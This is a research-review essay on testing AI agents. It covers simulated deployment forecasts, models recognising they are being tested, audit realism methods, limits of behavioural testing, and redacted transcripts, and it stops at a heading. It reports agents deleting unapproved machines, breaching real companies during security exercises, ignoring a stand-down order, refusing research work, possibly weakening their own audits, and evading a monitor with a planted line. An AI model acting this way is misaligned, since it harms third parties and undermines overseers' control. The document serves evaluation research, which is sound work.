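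Changing the judge may change the score. When OpenAI simulated the deployment of GPT-5.6 Sol and used that model as the judge, the judge mistook the simulated run for the real one only 42 percent of the time. The agent and the sample of sessions were also different, so the stronger judge may not fully explain the result.

Comparing how often the agent misbehaves in simulated and real sessions is a better check than asking a judge whether the simulation looks real. OpenAI reports that when GPT-5.4 repeated its own sessions with simulated tools, its rates of misaligned behaviour were just about within the error bars of the real ones. But the rates could also be similar because false blocks in some runs offset false successes in others. The container gives real results for commands that need only the code, but the results of actions that affect anything outside it, such as deleting cloud storage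 or sending messages, are still guesses.

OpenAI has since used the simulator for several releases. The simulator predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take severe actions more often than GPT-5.5. Severe actions are those that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to. OpenAI reports a rise of similar size in its monitoring of real internal work. In one real case, a user authorised the deletion of three virtual machines. The agent couldn't find them, so it picked three others without asking and deleted work on them, some of which may have been lost.

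This agreement is the best evidence so far that the method works for agents. However, some of the recorded sessions came from an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which makes the forecast easier than one based only on its predecessor. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and found about half as many flags for higher-severity behaviour as for GPT-5.6 Sol. That comparison is fair only if the simulator is equally realistic for both models.

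### Whether simulated conversations look like tests

Real openings should also make it harder for a model to tell that it is being tested. To check this, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 generate all the replies and used separate runs of GPT-5.2 to classify each conversation as real use or an evaluation. The classifier labelled 98.9 to 100 percent of the runs from traditional tests as evaluations. It also mislabelled 5.38 percent of production conversations as evaluations, and many of these came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork. OpenAI puts the share at 5.1 percent for simulated conversations.

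The traditional tests were easy to spot. They included a school mathematics competition and programming tasks that asked for a file called `solution.py`, and the classifier's reasoning relied mostly on such features of the format. A model that can identify a test when asked may not consider whether it is being tested while it works. The researchers therefore searched GPT-5.2's own reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment. They found such statements in 1.2 to 26.8 percent of runs from two groups of traditional alignment tests, and in 0.018 percent of production conversations. The rate in simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the production rate.

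These results show that an opening taken from real use doesn't look like a test. They provide less evidence about long agent runs, where tool results can reveal the test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that inconsistent simulated results can reveal the simulation and change what the model does.

More realism doesn't always make models less suspicious. According to a reply under the forum post, models also start to suspect a test when a real tool fails or when someone has edited a file since they last read it. A simulation in which nothing goes wrong could therefore arouse less suspicion than real work.

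### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's records, so Williams and colleagues tested whether WildChat could be used instead. WildChat is a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose users agreed to publication in return for free access to older ChatGPT models. The team had three newer models write the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations and compared the resulting rates with those in real use.

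Predictions from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for predictions from recent private conversations. WildChat predictions of which of two models would do better in a category were right 63.9 percent of the time.

A model's private reasoning can be the clearest sign that it is misleading the user, but outsiders usually can't read that reasoning. In the misalignment categories, the average error was a factor of 2.5 when the labelling model could read it and 3.1 when it couldn't. The difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.115), but with so few categories, the test could easily miss a real increase in error.

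*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) repeated the analysis with two more models and found average errors of 3.6 with the reasoning and 4.0 without it. Removing the reasoning reduced accuracy most for concealed uncertainty, where the error roughly tripled. The paper also reports that errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories most relevant to agents than in the others. That comparison can't use the same kind of average as the 3.6, which covers eight categories including those six, so the size of the gap is unclear. Its direction is plausible, since about two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two messages from the user.

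Researchers can also use public conversations to compare developers. Sheahan and Carroll collected replies from 15 models by four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge which replies were misaligned. For the 11 models they could compare, the resulting ranking almost matched the one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for auditing models in invented scenarios (a correlation of 0.97). They warn that both methods may mostly detect ordinary faults, such as made-up facts, and that an OpenAI judge may favor OpenAI's models. A different OpenAI judge produced nearly the same ranking, but both judges could share that bias.

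### How far the forecasts reach

Each simulation covers one turn, which in a chat is a single reply, so the method can't show what the new model would do after the user objects to that reply. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns in early experiments, but those experiments concerned the average rates of their categories. If an employee withdraws permission halfway through a clean-up, the important behaviour comes afterwards, and the simulation includes it only if an old record happens to stop at a similar point.

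The method also cannot reliably detect rare harm. OpenAI puts the detection limit at about one case in 200,000 messages, which would still mean 50 cases a day for a service that answers ten million messages daily. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 10 percent chance of containing at least one. Both accounts of the study therefore recommend keeping targeted tests for severe harm.

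Recorded conversations also provide little evidence about uses that don't exist yet. If a new model can manage a company's servers and its predecessor couldn't, people will give it tasks the predecessor never received. The small errors from changes in the openings were measured on successive models in one series, with broadly similar abilities.

All the rates depend on OpenAI's own labelling models. Because the same model labels the conversations before and after release, an error it makes in both sets doesn't add to the measured forecast error. If it flags a behaviour 35 times per 100,000 replies and 30 of those flags are wrong, the forecast could still match the measured rate almost perfectly. Williams and colleagues had validated their labelling models earlier, but say they may be imperfect.

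The monitor that labels coding sessions also has trouble with unfamiliar harm. According to its GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI removed known types of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions to simulate new ones. The monitor still rated 95 percent of the severe cases at level 2 or above on its scale from 0 to 4, but fewer than half at level 3. People mainly review sessions at levels 3 and 4.

No group outside OpenAI seems to have replicated the forecasts, and an outside group couldn't do so fully without a developer's private records. In press coverage, The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* repeats in its summary that the simulation predicted trends correctly 92 percent of the time, without mentioning that this figure covers only large changes.

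OpenAI hasn't checked all of its later forecasts. It published estimates for GPT-5.5 before the model's release, but then changed the simulation so much that it says it could no longer feasibly make a fair comparison with the real rates. A developer could avoid this by keeping a working copy of the old simulation and labelling instructions until it has measured the real rates.

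## Whether the agent can tell that it is being tested

An agent that believes a shared folder is part of a test may treat a contract in it differently than it would in a real folder. It might keep the contract because it expects someone to check, or delete it because it thinks losing a fake file harms no one. In both cases, the test gives the wrong estimate of how often the agent would cause harm in ordinary use. GPT-5.2 rarely mentioned being tested in OpenAI's simulated conversations, but most safety tests use invented scenarios, which models recognize as tests much more easily.

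### Recognising a test, mentioning it and acting on it

The term "evaluation awareness" covers several measurements. The easiest, used in the comparisons already described, is to ask a model which transcripts come from tests. This measures whether the model can recognise a test when asked to.

A researcher can also read the agent's reasoning during a run and count how often it mentions, unprompted, that it might be in a test. Ahlqvist and colleagues treat this count as a lower bound on awareness, because a model can suspect a test without writing that down. They treat how often the agent recognizes a test when asked as closer to an upper bound.

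The count of unprompted mentions also depends on what the researcher can read. In the UK AI Security Institute's case study, GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but Souly and colleagues had no access to its reasoning, and the model writes little text between tool calls. The count also depends on which model judges the transcripts. Ahlqvist and colleagues had one person rate 65 transcripts for how openly the model voiced suspicion. The average score from two recent judges, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had a correlation of 0.80 with the person's ratings, compared with 0.25 for GPT-5.4 given the same instructions.

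For the harm rate, what matters is whether the belief changes what the agent does. Suppose an agent believes it is being tested in a share $a$ of its test runs. If it does harm in a share $h_1$ of those runs and a share $h_0$ of the others, the test measures

$$h_{\text{test}} = a\,h_1 + (1-a)\,h_0$$

An agent that deletes the contract in 10 percent of runs, whatever it believes, will score 10 percent even if it recognises every test. Suppose instead that an agent deletes the contract in 10 percent of the runs it believes are real and in none of those it believes are tests. It will score 8.3 percent if it suspects a test in 17 percent of runs, and 1 percent if it suspects one in 90 percent. Asking a model to pick out tests gives a rough ceiling for $a$, the share of runs in which it suspects a test, but no information about the difference between $h_1$ and $h_0$, its deletion rates under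 the two beliefs. Measuring that difference requires an experiment that changes the agent's belief and then counts deletions.

Awareness of a test could also make an agent look worse than it is. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) describes an experiment that altered the internal activity of GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, while it ran, pushing it in directions associated with either scheming or sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). Both changes made the model more aware of being tested, by similar amounts. So a model that mentions a test may be eager to please rather than trying to hide something. If the researchers seem to be looking for misbehaviour, such a model might misbehave to please them, which would make the measured harm rate too high. This last step is a guess, because the experiment measured awareness and not behaviour.

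### Separating the task from the environment

A model can recognise a test from what it has been asked to do, or from details such as an odd tool result. Souly and colleagues separated the two by using records of their own work. Staff at the institute use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and the researchers rebuilt full transcripts of that use from the logged requests. They then made two comparisons:

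1. A language model summarised each real transcript as a task, and the simulator ran that task again with an invented user and invented tool results. The tasks in the real and simulated transcripts match, so any difference that a model notices comes from the environment.
2. The same simulator ran scenarios in which the agent helps with safety research at an AI company and has a chance to sabotage it. These transcripts differ from the real ones in the task as well.

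The simulator is an extended version of Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool. In the basic version, the model running the audit often invented suspiciously convenient tools and results that looked fake. The institute inspected the traffic between Claude Code and Anthropic's servers and copied Claude Code's tools, instructions and way of managing long conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared sabotage scenarios from the two versions and judged the institute's less like a test 74 percent of the time.

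As the first section reported, the models could barely pick out the simulated versions of ordinary tasks but did recognise the sabotage scenarios, often citing the sensitive, high-stakes situation. Souly and colleagues conclude that they have mostly addressed the cues in the environment that could reveal a test.

That conclusion has some weak points. According to the case study's summary, all the models failed to tell the ordinary transcripts apart, but this comparison did not include GPT-5. The real transcripts all came from Sonnet 4.5, while the simulated ones came from whichever model was judging, so differences in style could have helped or misled the judge. Most of the models did worse than guessing, but a score well below 50 percent would mean that the model detects a difference and draws the wrong conclusion from it, so it doesn't prove that the imitation is perfect.

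When an agent recognises a test from the task itself, the results may also be less distorted than they seem. If real requests of the same kind would make the agent equally suspicious, its behaviour in the test still resembles its behaviour in use. Souly and colleagues make this point themselves, though few models have yet been asked to do such sensitive work outside tests.

A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test without prompting in 12.7 percent of cases with reasoning off and 17.1 percent with reasoning on. The figures for Sonnet 4.5 were 26.5 and 36.3 percent. Many of these mentions were in passing, and the model often continued as though the task were real.

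Mentions of testing are also harder to count in Petri, because the simulator can rewind a conversation and try again when the agent becomes suspicious. If the agent mentions a test in the first two versions of a conversation but not in the third, the rate is zero if only the final version counts, one if a mention in any version counts, and two thirds if all three are averaged. Souly and colleagues average over all versions for their main figures on unprompted mentions. A rate based only on final versions would partly depend on how persistently the simulator retried.

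The institute confirmed no sabotage by any of the four models. A language-model judge flagged a few runs, but people reviewed a sample of them and found only false alarms. This is mildly reassuring, since most of the runs contained no mention of a test. However, Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to do the research, and a refusal is little evidence of whether the model would have sabotaged the work.

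In some scenarios, the agent was told that the research would change or replace the agent itself. This made the early Opus 4.5 more suspicious, but it didn't change how often the models refused overall. The researchers also saw such refusals outside the tests. Sonnet 4.5 declined to help format the scenario descriptions for their report, and it objected to a project that edited transcripts to make models report that they were in deployment. Two anecdotes can't show how often this happens, but they suggest that the models weren't refusing just because they thought they were being tested.

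### Refining each action and using a real harness

In September 2026, Ahlqvist and colleagues tested two ways of making Petri's audits more realistic. The first, critique refinement, works on every message or tool result that the simulator sends to the agent. It has four steps:

1. The simulator, Claude Sonnet 4.6, drafts the next message or result.
2. A copy of the model being tested reads the draft and criticises whatever makes it look like part of an audit.
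3. The simulator revises the draft.
4. Another copy of the tested model compares the old and new drafts and keeps the one that looks more like real use.

The main version runs the last three steps twice for each of four separate drafts, then compares the four results in pairs until one remains. By this description, simulating one action takes 31 model calls instead of one.

The second method, DISH, runs the agent inside the actual harness that developers use, such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex CLI, and intercepts its traffic. The agent therefore gets the real product's instructions, tool descriptions and automatic reminders, but the simulator still writes the users' messages and the tool results.

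As in the first section, the table shows how often a copy of the tested model rated the audit as more realistic than a transcript of real use. The critique-refinement figures come from about 149 varied scenarios, and the DISH figures come from 24 coding scenarios.

| Model tested | Ordinary audit | With critique refinement | Ordinary coding audit | With DISH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
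| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

Critique refinement helped with every model, but all of them still preferred the real transcript about three-quarters of the time or more. DISH produced statistically significant gains only for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, and it did not reduce unprompted mentions of a test. Combining DISH with four rounds of critique refinement gave the best result on the coding scenarios for every model, though for GPT-5.5 that result was still only 9 percent.

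These scores reflect both the task and the environment, because a sabotage scenario is compared with a routine chat or coding session. Ahlqvist and colleagues therefore also borrowed the institute's method and re-created 50 real coding sessions from their opening requests. For Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, the better of the two methods still won less than 20 percent of the time against the original session, much worse than the near-parity that Souly and colleagues reported for older models. Newer models may be better at spotting invented tool results, but the two studies also used different simulators and asked different questions.

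Critique refinement is expensive, so the researchers tested whether the money would be better spent on longer audits. They gave the ordinary simulator 235 turns instead of 30 and let it rewind. These audits cost 59 to 81 percent as much as critique refinement, or slightly more than critique refinement under an estimate that corrects for caching (reusing text the model has already processed). For Sonnet 4.6, the most realistic conversation from the long audits won 18 percent of its comparisons, compared with 28 percent for critique refinement. But the long audits found the worst behaviour, so they are more useful to a tester who isn't worried about models behaving differently because they suspect a test.

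### The tested model as its own critic

In critique refinement, copies of the same model play the agent, criticise the simulator, choose between drafts and judge the final realism. Some of the gain in realism could therefore come from tuning the audit to what that model rates as realistic. The model might rate a conversation as realistic but still respond, when acting as the agent, to a cue that it never mentions as a critic.

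One check doesn't rely on the tested model as a judge. A person rated transcripts for voiced suspicion without knowing which came from refined audits. On a scale from 0 to 1, the ratings were 0.33 lower with critique refinement, and the refined audit drew less suspicion in 31 of 52 matched pairs and more in four. The gain is therefore unlikely to be entirely an artefact. But the person could rate only suspicion that the model had voiced, and the refinement had removed the features that the model was most likely to remark on.

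The clearest evidence of bias is that a critic asking for more realism can steer the simulator away from the dangerous situation it was supposed to create. GPT-5.5 did this often. Only 9 percent of its critiques took the scenario's purpose into account, compared with 49 percent for Opus 4.8. The score for how well its audits followed the scenario fell from 0.88 to 0.73. In a trial on the ten worst-affected scenarios, replacing GPT-5.5 with Opus 4.8 as the critic restored the purpose of the audit, while replacing it as the agent or as the judge of drafts did not.

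The gains in realism still held when the researchers looked only at scenarios that the simulator had followed about as well as before. They also saw no sign of a model reasoning about how to weaken its own audit, though they did not investigate this possibility. To pass, a model could deliberately give plausible advice that makes the audit ineffective, and that advice might look much like GPT-5.5's. Using a different model as the critic would remove this opportunity, but it might also make the audit less convincing to the model being tested.

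### Whether more realism changes conduct

Ahlqvist and colleagues also measured misbehaviour, making theirs one of the few experiments to test how changing the cues affects behaviour. On a set of 50 scenarios, Sonnet 4.6's score for concerning behaviour, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.23 in ordinary audits to 0.35 in refined ones. The scores of Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash also rose, while that of GPT-5.5 fell.

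The transcripts suggest that Sonnet 4.6 behaved better in the ordinary audits because the harm was easier to recognise, which is a simpler explanation than that it knew it was being tested. In one scenario, the agent is a shopping assistant for an illegal drug market. The ordinary audit makes this explicit and opens with a blunt request for drugs, which every model refuses. In the refined audit, the instructions read like those of any online shop and the user writes like a customer worried about scams. Sonnet 4.6 searched the listings and returned a ranked table of sellers before it caught itself a turn later. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 still refused.

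GPT-5.5's score fell for a similar reason. In the ordinary audit, at a simulated power station, GPT-5.5 was shown falsified emissions reports and alerted the regulator even though a manager had ordered it to stand down. The refined audit did not escalate that far, and GPT-5.5 raised the matter internally. Across all scenarios, the number of GPT-5.5 transcripts with serious unrequested initiatives fell from 13 in the ordinary audit to 5 in the refined one. The number in which Sonnet 4.6 seriously went along with a harmful request that looked legitimate rose from 4 to 19.

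The refined audits are also longer and build up more slowly, so the agents faced different requests as well as fewer signs of a test. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the change came from the agents' beliefs about whether they were being tested. Ahlqvist and colleagues also cite work on Google's Gemini agents in which more realistic environments and fewer nudges to misbehave reduced measured sabotage to almost nothing. That change is in the opposite direction, but its cause is also unclear because the realism and the nudges changed together.

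A better experiment would keep the request and the tools fixed and vary only the cues that suggest a test. With the shared folder, a tester could run the same clean-up with ordinary file names and with names like `dummy1`, confirm that the second set makes the agent more likely to suspect a test, and compare the deletions. A file called `dummy1` also looks less valuable, which could itself affect what the agent deletes, so using several unrelated cues would help.

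Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, had more control because he built the bad behaviour himself. He trained two small open models, from the Qwen and Llama families, on examples in which a cue triggers a fault, such as agreeing with a flat-earther or writing insecure code after a certain date. During this training, he penalised the model whenever a small classifier could detect the cue in the model's internal state. In the flat-earth case with Qwen, the classifier's accuracy fell to chance at about half the penalty needed to stop the model from agreeing. In the insecure-code case, the fault disappeared even though the classifier could still detect the cue.

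So a model can act on a cue that is hard to detect inside it, or ignore one that is easy to detect. These are toy cases that measure each fault with a single fixed prompt and use cues that have little to do with real tests. But they show why researchers can't infer how a model behaves from a measurement of its awareness, whether they ask the model or examine its internals.

### What tests can't identify

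Another argument is that no amount of testing can show whether an agent is safe if it can tell a test from real use. One assistant might never delete a contract on hold, while another avoids deleting one only when the folder looks like a test. Both would get perfect scores, however many times the test was run.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, turns this into a theorem. Let $h$ be a history of observations and actions, and let $z$ be whatever the agent picks up about its situation, such as odd file names. An agent chooses action $a$ with probability $\pi(a \mid h, z)$. The theorem has three assumptions:

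- The tester sees behaviour on only a finite set of histories.
- The agent's choices may depend on $z$.
- There are two different agents that behave identically on all the tested histories and differently on some others.

The probability that a test produces a particular history of $t$ steps is

$$P_\pi(h_t) = \sum_z P(z \mid \text{test}) \prod_{i=1}^{t} P(o_i \mid h_{i-1})\,\pi(a_i \mid h_{i-1}, o_i, z)$$

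The first factor and the observations $o_i$ come from the test, so they are the same for both agents. The agents' choices are the same by assumption. Every history therefore has the same probability for both agents, and no oracle that uses only these histories can tell them apart better than chance.

The proof is correct, but its conclusion follows almost entirely from the third assumption, that the two agents can't be told apart on the tested histories. The argument also holds for an agent that doesn't know tests exist, because any finite test leaves some situations out. Awareness of testing makes the problem worse in practice. A tester can normally fill a gap by adding more situations, but if the agent reacts to a sign that is present in every test, more tests of the same kind will never show how it behaves without that sign.

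An agent can also pass a test and then fail in use without intending to deceive. One of Santos-Grueiro's examples is a simulated robot that has to cross a bridge over lava. All 1,000 test layouts have visible guardrails, but in use half of them are missing. A robot that has only learned to follow guardrails passes every test but walks into the lava when the guardrails are missing.

The theorem doesn't show that any real agent is like the second assistant, or how likely that is. Santos-Grueiro showed that such an agent can exist by training a small Llama model to comply when the prompt openly signals an evaluation and to behave differently when the same intent is only implied. Because the model was trained to do this, the result doesn't show that agents develop the behavior without such training. Tests are also still useful for finding faults, since an agent that deletes the contract in a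 test has certainly deleted it. But a clean score alone can't rule out an agent that behaves well only when it sees signs of a test.

The obvious response is to remove the signs, and Santos-Grueiro's side-channel paper bounds how much this achieves. Let $I$ be the information, in natural units, that everything the agent sees carries about whether it is in a test, with tests and real use equally common. If each run is either harmful or safe, then

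$$|h_{\text{test}} - h_{\text{real}}| \le \sqrt{2I}$$

If the agent's surroundings carry no information about the test, the two rates are equal, but the bound loosens quickly as that information increases. If an agent can tell whether a single transcript comes from a test 62 percent of the time, and its guess captures all the available information, then $I$ is about 0.029 and the rates could differ by 24 percentage points. To guarantee a difference of at most one point, accuracy would have to stay below about 50.5 percent, and a tester would need some 38,000 transcripts to measure it that precisely. The bound therefore can't provide a practical guarantee for rare harms. For most agents, the difference is presumably far smaller than the bound allows, although the formula can't establish this.

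The bound also requires the same action to be equally harmful in both settings, but Santos-Grueiro's notation lets the harm depend on the setting. When it does, the bound can fail. If the simulated server allows a deletion that the real one blocks, the two harm rates differ even for an agent that can't tell the servers apart.

### When the agent takes real systems for a test

An agent can also make the opposite mistake and take something real for part of a test. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had begun looking for such incidents after OpenAI reported that some of its own models had broken out of a test and reached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

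The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the agent has to retrieve hidden information from a fictional company's network. The instructions said that the network was simulated and that there was no internet access, but the environment was connected to the internet. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular.

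Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six that reached an outside organisation. Kumari, in *Anthropic says its AI models breached three companies during security tests*, gives the most detail on the agents' reasoning. Four of the six runs involved Claude Opus 4.7. The fictional company had the same name as a real one, and when the agent couldn't reach the simulated target, it found the real company and got into a production database. In two of those four runs, the agent acknowledged in its reasoning that the target seemed real but concluded that it must be part of the exercise. Anthropic describes this as the only incident in which a model kept attacking after recognising that the system was probably real.

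The other two incidents involved one run each. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded, and an internal research model got into a production system but stopped once it recognised that the system was real. According to Financial Express' *How Anthropic’s Claude AI ‘gained unauthorised access’ to 3 organisations*, Anthropic found no evidence that any model was pursuing a goal of its own, and said that in most cases the models acted while "holding a false belief about whether the environment was real".

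The research model's decision to stop suggests that the belief affected its behavior. The two Opus 4.7 runs are more worrying, because the agent noted evidence of a real target in its own reasoning and explained it away. Its instructions had said that everything was simulated, so the inference wasn't absurd. But six runs are too few to estimate how often an agent would reason like this, and one in 23,500 isn't the rate of the mistake, since most runs probably never encountered a real target.

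The same mistake could happen outside a test. In OpenAI's experiment, GPT-5.2 sometimes mistook real conversations for evaluations. If an assistant in a real office decided that the shared folder was practice material, it might delete the contract, believing that this would do no harm. Agents that spend much of their training in simulations have some reason to assume they are in one, although nobody has measured how often deployed agents do harm because of this assumption.

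A tester can check for the mistake safely in a sealed environment. The tester adds a simulated computer with clear signs that it belongs to an outside company and counts how often the agent leaves it alone. The instructions should list the systems the agent may touch instead of assuring it that nothing is real. An agent can follow such a list without working out whether it is in a test, and the list still protects outsiders if someone has left the network connected.

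## What summarised, partial and redacted transcripts leave out

Anthropic found its models' six intrusions by searching its own records. Outsiders rarely have access to such records, and usually get a transcript that is shortened, missing events that nobody logged, or stripped of names and secrets by the developer. A judge who works from the transcript can't consider facts it omits, and sometimes those facts determine whether the agent did harm.

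### Three losses in the shared folder

In each row below, a safe run and a harmful run of the clean-up leave the same transcript.

| Loss | Safe run | Harmful run | Transcript of either run |
|---|---|---|---|
| A summary drops a check | The agent reads the details of two old invoices, finds no hold and deletes them | The agent deletes the same invoices because of their dates alone | "Deleted two old files and told the employee" |
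| A partial log omits an approval | The agent asks about the contract, receives the lawyers' written release and deletes it | The agent reads the hold flag and deletes the contract without asking | Three tool calls: list, read details, delete |
| A redaction hides a name | The agent deletes an old invoice | The agent deletes the contract | A call to `delete_file` with the name blacked out |

The agent that skips the check breaks the rules only if the policy requires one, and in this folder it deletes nothing of value. But it would also have deleted a contract on hold if the folder had contained one. To predict how the agent will behave in other folders, a tester therefore needs to know whether it checked, as well as the outcome.

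A developer who still has the full trace can recover what a summary or redaction left out. An approval that nobody logged is missing from the full trace too, and the only evidence of it may be a letter in the lawyers' mailbox.

### When two runs become the same text

Let $r$ be the process that turns a trace into a transcript, and suppose that a safe run and a harmful run both come out as the text $t$:

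$$r(\tau_{\text{safe}}) = r(\tau_{\text{harmful}}) = t$$

A judge who receives only $t$ flags it with some probability $f$, and that probability is the same whichever run produced it. On runs like these, the judge's sensitivity is $f$ and its specificity is $1 - f$, so

$$Se + Sp = f + (1 - f) = 1$$

Using a stronger model or a panel of experts might change $f$, but $Se + Sp$ would still equal 1. The formula for correcting a reported harm rate divides by $Se + Sp - 1$, which is zero here, so the tester can't calculate the true rate from the reported one.

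The judge can still use background knowledge about how often such runs are harmful. If 2 in every 100 runs with this text are harmful, a judge that passes all of them will be right 98 percent of the time but miss every harmful run. A judge that can also answer "undetermined" is more useful here than one that has to choose between "safe" and "harmful".

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) describes two AgentDojo runs in which the agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In one run, the money goes to a supplier whose account number appears in the transaction history, and in the other, it goes to an attacker whose account number appears only in the text of an email. A log that keeps the tool names but omits the account numbers is identical for both runs.

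No judge can recover a difference that the transcript leaves out. This limit is separate from the judging errors described earlier, where the judge in Claw-Eval missed many violations that a better judge might have caught, even though it had the whole transcript.

### Runs that the developer withholds

For some runs, outsiders may get no transcript at all. Suppose a developer carries out 1,000 test runs, publishes 900 and withholds 100, and a reader finds 45 violations in the published ones. If none of the withheld runs contains a violation, the rate is 45 in 1,000, or 4.5 percent. If all of them do, it is 145 in 1,000, or 14.5 percent. With $k$ violations in $n$ published runs and $m$ withheld runs, the rate $p$ over all the runs must satisfy

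$$\frac{k}{n+m} \le p \le \frac{k+m}{n+m}$$

The width of this range is $m/(n+m)$, the share of runs withheld. Ten times as many runs wouldn't narrow it if the developer still withheld a tenth of them. Runs whose verdict can't be determined from the transcript also count towards $m$. The range covers only these 1,000 runs, and a forecast for future runs would also have sampling error.

The rate among the runs that were not withheld, 45 out of 900 or 5 percent, is a fair estimate for all runs only if the developer chose which runs to withhold without regard to what happened in them, which is seldom the case. A run in which an agent found a way into a server contains instructions for repeating the attack, so the developer has a good reason to withhold it. A run may also be missing because the log broke off after many hours, and longer runs give an agent more opportunities to do harm. Some developers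 may not want to publish embarrassing results.

If the developer in the example withheld 40 percent of the runs with violations and about 8 percent of the others, there were 75 violations in all, and the true rate was 7.5 percent. The bias can also go the other way. A developer that withholds every run containing real customers' data may remove mostly ordinary office work, and the published runs will then have a higher violation rate than the full set.

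### Approvals that nobody recorded

Kekatos and colleagues measured how much a missing approval matters to a program that judges traces. They used runtime verification, a method from software engineering in which a program checks a record of events against formal rules. The rules can refer to earlier events and to how long ago they happened. For example, the rule for deletions is

$$\square\, \forall a.\; \big(\text{destructive}(a) \rightarrow \blacklozenge\, \text{approved}(a)\big)$$

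The square means "at every point in the run", and the diamond means "at some earlier point". The rule therefore requires an earlier approval for any destructive action. Four similar rules cover switching off a protection, committing money, sending data out, and changing settings or operating a device.

The study applied the rules to runs that other researchers had already published, so no agent acted during it. The AgentDojo runs came from GPT-4o without any added defence. STAC is a collection of attacks in which every tool call except the last looks harmless.

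| Recorded runs | Number | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, successful attacks | 1,931 | 70.1% |
| AgentDojo, benign runs | 123 | 29.3% |
| STAC, attacks | 483 | 71.8% |
| R-Judge, unsafe records | 301 | 23.6% |
| R-Judge, safe records | 270 | 16.3% |

The rules caught most of the attacks in AgentDojo and STAC, but they raised too many false alarms to be practical for blocking actions. If one run in a hundred contained a successful attack and the AgentDojo rates applied, about 98 percent of the flags would be false. STAC contains only attacks, so it provides no false-alarm rate. The rules did badly on R-Judge because the harm there often comes from what the agent wrote, such as unsafe advice, rather than the type of action it took.

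The false alarms come more from the records than from the logic. None of the AgentDojo runs contains an approval, and only 6 of the 483 STAC attacks do. Without a recorded approval, a rule that requires one flags every deletion or payment, whether or not anyone would have objected. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a simple list of risky words would have produced the same verdicts. None of the three collections records when each call happened, so nobody can use them to test a rule such as "the approval must be less than 24 hours old".

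Inferring approvals from tool names is also unreliable. The study's program at first treated "ack" in a tool's name as a sign of approval, but those letters also appear in the names of unrelated Slack tools. Fixing this and a related mistake raised the share of AgentDojo attacks caught from 61.6 to 70.1 percent.

### Why the approvals are missing

In AgentDojo, the user writes one message at the start and the agent then works alone. Nobody is there to approve its actions, so more careful logging would not have recorded any approval. In STAC, users do write again. A strict search of their messages found words of permission in 8.1 percent of the attacks, but those words came before the harmful step in only 0.6 percent.

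Kekatos and colleagues searched 1,980 recorded runs from τ-bench, whose policy tells the agent to ask the customer before changing anything. The customers wrote about seven messages per run, and in 52.5 percent of the runs they gave explicit permission before the agent made a change. When a log shows no approval, a judge can't tell from the log alone whether the agent didn't ask, nobody could have answered, or someone answered and the log left it out.

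### What each field adds

The researchers then tested how much each kind of information contributes by starting with only the type of action in AgentDojo's banking tasks and adding one field at a time.

| What the rule can use | Successful attacks flagged | Benign runs flagged | Flagged runs that escape after one planted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of action | 79.2% | 44.0% | not applicable |
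| Payee as well | 70.0% | 24.0% | 94% |
| Source of the payee's details as well | 70.0% | 24.0% | 0% |
| Approvals as well | no data | no data | no data |
| Times and states as well | no data | no data | no data |

When the payee's identity is available, the rule can allow transfers to accounts that appear in earlier account data, which removes many false alarms. The fall in the false alarm rate from 44 to 24 percent is a difference of only five runs, because there were just 25 benign runs. Across 700 benign banking runs by all the models, the more specific rule removed 75 false alarms, or about 11 percentage points, which is a better estimate of the gain.

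The last column covers an attacker who knows about the rule. If the attacker plants a line that looks like an entry in the account history, the program mistakes the attacker's account for a known one, and 94 percent of the flagged transfers escape detection. The fix is to trust an account number only if the agent's own lookup returned it. The original and fixed versions give the same results on ordinary runs, so a test without an attacker can't show that the source of the payee's details matters. The fixed version would still fail against an attacker who controls the lookup tool.

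The bottom two rows are empty because the 1,545 banking runs contain no approvals or times. Kekatos and colleagues therefore propose that benchmarks record twelve fields for every event: the time, the actor, the tool, the action, the object, the recipient, the source of the data, the approval, the session, the state before, the state after, and how far the source can be trusted.

For the deletion of the contract, such a record would contain the file's name, its hold flag and the lawyers' release, if there was one. It would also have a separate entry for the agent's check of the details. A judge could then tell the runs apart in all three pairs from the shared folder. This record is a proposal, and the researchers did not build or test a benchmark that includes all twelve fields. They also point out that the field for approvals stays empty unless the test includes a user who can give them.

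### Hiding names in system logs

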